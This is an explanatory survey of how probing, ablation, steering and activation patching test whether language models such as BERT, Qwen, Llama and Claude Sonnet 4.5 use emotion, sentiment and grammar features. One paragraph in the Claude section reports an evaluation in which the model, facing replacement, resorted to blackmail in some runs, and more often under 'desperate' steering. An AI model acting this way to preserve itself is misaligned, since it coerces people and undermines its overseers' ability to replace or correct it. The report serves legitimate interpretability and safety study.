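Models sometimes use the features that probes find, but a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether they do. Probes can read where phrases begin and end fairly well from BERT's hidden states, yet removing that information hardly affects the words BERT predicts. Removing emotion directions from two small Qwen models makes them worse at judging tweets, although part of the damage may come from the size of the change rather than the loss of emotion information. Pushing hidden states along an emotion or tone direction changes what several models write, though sometimes only when the push is very large. The layer where a probe does best can also be far from the layer where a change most affects the output.

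### What different interventions can show

Ablation removes a feature from the hidden states, steering adds a direction to them, and activation patching replaces some of them with states from another run. Unlike a probe alone, all three methods measure how changing the hidden states while the model runs affects its output.

Suppose a model stores a review's sentiment s, which is +1 or −1, three times, as the hidden state (s, s, s). Its verdict is the sign of a score, which is twice the first number plus the second, so it ignores the third. A probe on any of the three numbers would be 100% accurate. For a positive review, the interventions give these results:

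| Change to the hidden state (1, 1, 1) | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Positive |
| Remove the third number | 3 | Positive |
| Remove the second number | 2 | Positive |
| Remove the first number | 1 | Positive |
| Remove the first and second numbers | 0 | Undecided |
| Copy the first number from a negative review | −1 | Negative |
| Add −4 to the second number | −1 | Negative |

The model never uses the third number, although a probe can read it perfectly. It uses the other two, but an ablation that removed one at a time and checked only whether the verdict changed would miss both, because each makes up for the loss of the other. Patching the first number moves the score twice as far as removing it, because patching replaces the number with its opposite, while removal sets it to zero. Steering can reverse the verdict through the second number, but only with a push more than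 three times as large as the number. Successful steering therefore shows that the output responds to a direction, but it doesn't show that the direction normally decides the output.

### Removing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing what a probe finds to test whether the model uses it. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and removed the directions it used from BERT's hidden states. They repeated this with new probes, each trained on what was left, until no linear probe beat always guessing the most common label by more than a percentage point. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

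The table shows the results for the last layer of BERT-base, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Most common label | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
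| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a feature that a probe can read but that isn't needed for the output. Part of speech is the clearest example of one that is needed, because removing the 12 tags lowered performance by 28 points more than removing the same number of random directions. Removing grammatical relations lowered performance by 87 points, but this result is much weaker than it looks. It involved removing 738 of 768 directions, which destroys nearly everything, and removing as many random directions lowered performance by 82 points.

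Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with importance. The rank correlation was close to zero (about 0.09 in magnitude), but with only six properties it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The phrase boundaries are better evidence for their conclusion than the correlation.

The input in this experiment also included each word BERT had to predict, so BERT mostly had to copy it. When a mask hid the word, as it usually did in training, BERT's accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, slightly more than the random controls did. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when it has to infer a word from its context.

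With the words masked, removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy far more for some words than for others. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one sentence, the prediction changed from "and" to "rotate".

### Why the size of a change matters

Random directions are the usual control for ablation. In the sentiment ablations by Tigges and colleagues, removing them did almost no harm. But removing random directions usually changes the hidden states much less than removing a feature does, and a larger change can do more harm regardless of what is removed.

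Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, corrected for this. They used GoEmotions, a collection of texts with emotion labels, to find directions for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. Each direction is the average hidden state for one emotion minus the average for the other seven. The eight directions add up to zero, so they span only seven dimensions. They used layer 14 of Qwen2.5-0.5B and layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B, chosen without looking at sentiment labels.

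A logistic regression on a tweet's eight emotion scores separated positive from negative tweets with 88.66% accuracy in the 0.5B model and 90.70% in the 3B model. Probes on the full hidden state did only about 3 points better, and probes on seven random dimensions scored 53% and 54%. Most of the sentiment information that a probe could find was therefore available from the emotion directions.

To test whether the model's own answers depended on these directions, Khan and colleagues removed them at every token of the text and compared the model's scores for "positive" and "negative". If Q is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 spanning the emotion space, the changed state is

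h′ = h − βQQᵀh

Setting β = 1 removes the emotion component completely. On tweets, this lowered accuracy by 9.33 points in the 0.5B model and 9.67 in the 3B model, compared with 0.78 and 0.46 points for removing seven random dimensions.

The two changes were very different in size, though. In a space with d dimensions, seven random dimensions contain on average 7/d of a vector's squared length, which is 0.78% in the 0.5B model (d = 896) and 0.34% in the 3B model (d = 2,048). Removing the emotion space changed 4.66% and 8.10%, respectively, or about 6 and 24 times as much.

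To make the comparison fairer, the team reduced β for each text until both removals changed the hidden states by the same amount. The table shows how much more accuracy the models lost from emotion removal than from random removal, averaged over 50 random spaces. Each test used 600 texts.

| Model | Dataset | Extra loss (points) | 95% interval | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
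| 0.5B | Tweets | 2.39 | 1.21 to 3.67 | Yes |
| 3B | Tweets | 1.10 | 0.22 to 2.05 | Yes, barely (p = 0.042) |
| 0.5B | SST-2 | 0.66 | −0.10 to 1.49 | No |
| 3B | SST-2 | 0.57 | 0.12 to 1.09 | No |

The correction is necessary because the team made eight comparisons, including four with a cleaned-up version of the directions. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 would be 34%. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven, and so on. After this correction, all four tweet results stayed below 0.05 and all four SST-2 results were above it. A stricter set of intervals included zero for the 3B model on tweets as well, so only the 0.5B result on tweets is secure.

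The matched test removes only part of the emotion component, so it doesn't measure what the models would lose without the emotion directions. The size of the change grows with β², so β, the fraction removed, must have been about √(0.77/4.66) = 0.41 in the 0.5B model and √(0.35/8.10) = 0.21 in the 3B model. This left more than half of the component in the 0.5B model and about four fifths in the 3B model. The extra losses show that a small change along the emotion directions does more harm than an equally small random one.

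Another way to match the control to the full removal would be to enlarge the control. Removing about 42 random directions from the 0.5B model, or 166 from the 3B model, would change the hidden states as much as removing the whole emotion space. The paper doesn't include this control, which would show how much of the 9-point losses comes from the size of the change alone.

The smaller effect on SST-2 fits the probe results. On film reviews, the emotion scores did 7 and 12 points worse than the full hidden state, so the emotion directions capture less of the sentiment there. The test doesn't show whether the models use emotion itself, because removing emotion also removes much of the general sentiment feature. The emotion space contains 57–59% of the squared length of a sentiment direction computed from tweets, compared with about 1% or less for seven random dimensions.

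### Information missing from the model's answer

A hidden state can contain sentiment information that the model's answer doesn't reflect. Khan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the gap between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative", then added the eight emotion scores. On tweets, the emotion scores raised accuracy from 85.88% to 92.14% in the 0.5B model and from 92.48% to 94.03% in the 3B model.

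Part of the gain probably came from the classifiers learning this dataset's labeling conventions. When the team applied the same classifiers to Amazon reviews without retraining, the emotion scores raised the 0.5B model's accuracy by only 0.52 points and lowered the 3B model's by 0.30. Classifiers trained on SST-2 transferred somewhat better, with gains of 1.58 points for the 0.5B model and 0.04 for the 3B model. The smaller model does seem to contain some readable sentiment information that its answers don't use, but much less than the tweet results suggest.

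### Removal tests that leave out the output

Some ablations measure only the hidden states, so they are closer to probing than to a test of whether the model uses a feature. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied how tone and audience affect sentiment. GPT-4o wrote positive and negative versions of 221 everyday events in four tones and for four audiences, a total of 3,536 texts. The researchers ran the texts through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and for each pair subtracted the negative version's hidden state from the positive one's.

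Averaged over all events, these differences pointed in nearly the same direction for every tone and audience, with a median cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 to a shared sentiment direction. In individual pairs, however, removing the shared direction left 83–91% of the difference's length.

The shared direction accounts for 17–30% of the squared length of a typical difference between two versions of an event, while a random direction would account for about 0.03% or less. The remainder includes differences in wording, which largely cancel out in an average but not in a single pair, so its size doesn't mean that most of the sentiment lies elsewhere. But the remainder wasn't all noise, because a simple classifier could still identify the tone or audience from it more often than with shuffled labels.

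Du and colleagues then removed the three dimensions that best captured tone or audience. Scores on several measures of how well the tones or audiences separated fell to 46–64% of their original values, while removing three random dimensions barely changed them. The team edited stored vectors and did not run a model on the altered states, so the result shows where the information is but not whether the model uses it.

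Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for the neurons and attention heads that produce the emotional tone of a model's replies. They told Llama-3.2-3B to "always reply in anger", or in one of five other emotions, and computed a direction for each emotion at every layer. They then ranked neurons by how strongly each pushed the hidden state along the emotion's direction. Zeroing the top two to four neurons per layer sharply reduced how far the hidden states lay along that direction, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing.

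That drop is partly a result of the method, because the team chose the neurons for their contribution to the quantity it then measured. The evidence for attention heads is weaker in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. Removing one chosen head per layer lowered the emotion score by an average of 107 across the six emotions, while removing one random head per layer lowered it by 129. With eight heads per layer, removing the chosen heads lowered the score by 512, compared with 323 for random heads.

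### Steering emotion and tone

Steering experiments usually measure the output, and most of them succeed. They also use pushes of very different sizes. The table gives each push as a share of the hidden state's length:

| Model | Direction | Size of push | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Positive minus negative emotions | 5%, at one layer | Shifts the sentiment score on tweets by 1.21, compared with at most 0.59 for 50 random directions |
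| Llama-3.2-3B | Six emotions | 14%, at each of ten layers | 91.2% of replies have the intended emotion |
| Llama 3 8B | Four tones | 78%, at one layer | A judge prefers the steered text's tone in 92.8% of comparisons |

The sizes for the two Llama models are calculated from the papers' formulas. Du and colleagues multiply a direction of length 1 by 50 times the hidden state's root-mean-square value. The root-mean-square value is the state's length divided by √4096 = 64, so the change is 50/64, or 78%, of that length. A change that large can show that tone is adjustable, but it provides little evidence of how much the tone direction matters in an ordinary run.

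The tone experiment separates tone from sentiment. Du and colleagues removed the shared sentiment direction from each push, and 150 of 152 steered texts kept the positive or negative outcome that the prompt specified. They also compared the results with random directions and wrong tones, so the size of the push alone doesn't explain the change in tone.

Khan and colleagues' results show how a direction can work well for a probe but poorly for steering. Their original direction from negative to positive emotions moved the 3B model's score on tweets by only 0.28, less than the strongest random direction did. After they removed patterns common in neutral text, the direction moved the score by 1.21. Yet probes on the two sets of emotion scores were about equally accurate, at 90.70% and 90.09%. A probe can combine the eight scores to cancel out an irrelevant component, whereas a steering vector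 adds that component to the hidden state along with the useful part.

Wang and colleagues got even better results by adjusting about 560 selected neurons and attention heads throughout the model. With this "circuit", GPT-4o-mini judged that 99.65% of Llama's replies had the intended emotion. Asking for the emotion in the prompt worked in 98.96% of cases, so the advance is in the mechanism rather than the degree of control.

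The method transferred poorly to Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary steering worked more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise, but less than 5% for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Even at double strength, adjusting the circuit succeeded in only 66% of cases overall and 18% for anger. The team suspects that safety training makes the model harder to steer toward negative emotions. If so, failed steering is weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a feature, because other training can block the feature's expression.

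### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. The researchers averaged the hidden states for each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions to get an "emotion vector".

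The team compared how strongly these vectors were present with how much they affected the output. They had Claude choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. An activity's score correlated at 0.71 with the strength of "blissful" in its hidden states, and at −0.74 with that of "hostile". Steering with "blissful" raised scores by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, these changes would move an activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to 77% and 15%, respectively.

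Across 35 emotions, how strongly an emotion vector correlated with preferences predicted how steering with it changed them (r = 0.85). The relationship in BERT was near zero, but that comparison covered six properties with little in common, whereas emotion vectors differ from one another mainly in how positive or negative they are. Much of the 0.85 could therefore come from a single positive–negative feature that influences preferences.

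Steering also affected behaviour not directly linked to emotional wording. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an AI assistant, learned that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" with a vector 5% as long as a typical hidden state raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to 0%. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so neither negative emotion in general nor simply disturbing the hidden state explains the increase.

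The same study includes a probe whose accuracy was misleading. A logistic regression that classified 15 emotions, trained partly on dialogues in which a character hid or didn't express a feeling, scored between 39% and 83% on different kinds of held-out dialogue, where chance is 6.7%. But the passages it responded to most in ordinary documents had little emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

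### Do good and bad news peak at different layers?

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) used activation patching to find where three small Llama and Qwen models process good and bad news. Each test had a neutral prompt, such as "I just received an email about my PhD program today", and two alternatives in which the writer "got accepted into" or "got rejected from" the program. The output score compared the probabilities of words such as "congratulations" with those of words such as "sorry" and "noted".

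For each layer, Venkatesh copied hidden states from the good-news or bad-news run into the neutral run and measured the change in the score. The largest effect typically came at 14–27% of the model's depth for bad news and at 53–66% for good news. In all three models, this difference is far larger than chance would produce, but its meaning depends on which tokens Venkatesh patched, which the paper doesn't specify for the layer comparison.

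Patching every token can't show which layer matters. Each layer uses only the hidden states that enter it, so replacing all of them at any layer makes the rest of the run identical to the good-news or bad-news run. The effect would be the same at every layer, apart from rounding and the treatment of padding. The reported peaks are meaningful only if Venkatesh patched fewer tokens.

If the experiment patched only the final token, the peaks should be late for both kinds of news. Early patches would do almost nothing, because information about the news would not yet have reached that token, and late patches would carry over most of the news's effect. However, the paper defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change in the score, and bad news lowers the score. If the calculation kept the sign, the maximum for bad news would be the layer where patching lowered the score least, which would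 be an early one. The definition could therefore produce the reported pattern even if both kinds of news had their largest effect in late layers.

The paper's heat maps, which show the results of patching one token at a time, show a similar contrast around the words that give the outcome. They cover only one example per model and type of news, so they aren't enough to answer the question.

The steering results also give little support for an early bad-news feature. Adding the good-news direction raised the score on 92–100% of neutral prompts. The bad-news direction, which came from the early peak, had the opposite of the expected effect in Llama and a weak effect in the Qwen models.

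Venkatesh also ran a "flip test" to rule out that the models respond only to the topic. A pair of prompts passes if the good news raises the score and the bad news lowers it. The pass rates were 69%, 80% and 85%, which Venkatesh compares with a chance rate of 50%. But passing requires two correct signs, so independent coin flips would pass only 25% of the time. A model that responded only to the topic would almost never pass, because it would respond to both prompts in the same way.

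The results are thus further above chance than the paper states, but the test adds almost nothing to simpler figures that the paper also reports. Llama's score moved in the right direction for 79% of the good news and 88% of the bad news. If the two were independent, 70% of pairs would pass (0.79 × 0.88), and 69% did. The products for the Qwen models, 79% and 85%, match their observed pass rates equally well. The test also provides no information about layers, and a model that only recognized words such as "accepted" and "rejected" would pass it.

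### Why the best layers can differ

In several models, the layers that are easiest to read are not the ones where interventions have the most effect:

| Model and feature | Where probes do best | Where interventions work best |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, part of speech of a masked word | Last layers | Around layer 3, and layer 12 |
| BERT, part of speech of a visible word | Above 80% at every layer | Layer 11 |
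| MDLM, sentiment | Layer 8 | Layers 5–7 |

All three rows concern 12-layer models. The sentiment figures come from *Steering Without Breaking*, and the others from Elazar and colleagues.

One reason for the mismatch is that the residual stream can keep a feature after the model has finished using it. A probe can still read the feature in later layers, but removing it there no longer affects the output.

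Removing a feature from an early layer can also have little effect because later layers restore it. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on the layers above came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. After removal from the upper layers, they fell 17 to 46 points short. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers can rebuild the feature from what remains. A small change in the output after an early removal therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't use the feature.

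When the words were masked, later layers recovered much less of the information removed early. With part of speech removed from layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 33–42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag. BERT has to infer a masked word's part of speech from context, and it seems to start doing so in early layers, well before the layer where probes can read the answer most easily.

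Steering is limited near the end of the model because the change has few layers left to spread through, even if a probe reads the feature well there. Late patching has the same limitation.

A probe may also find a simpler version of the feature than the one that shapes the output. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a linear probe identified the emotion perfectly at layer 0. The instruction named the emotion, so the first round of attention could have copied the word to the final token. The hidden states of the replies formed clear emotion clusters only from layer 9, and steering succeeded at layers 11 to 20.

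Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a similar progression. Its early layers mostly reflect the emotional tone of the current word, while later layers reflect its meaning in context. Sofroniew and colleagues compared messages in which a user reported feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. The early layers barely differed between the two messages, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was stronger for the dangerous dose. A probe trained on labels that depend mainly on individual words could therefore do best in early layers, even if the model's reply depends on later ones. The hashtag labels on the Emotion tweets may be labels of this kind.

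The choice of token also matters. In eight conversations with Claude, the emotion vectors at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, correlated with those in the reply at 0.87. Those at the punctuation mark that ended the user's message correlated with the reply at 0.59, and the correlation between the two tokens was only 0.11. In a chat, the final token may therefore be a good place to predict or change the tone of the reply, but a poor place to read how the user feels.
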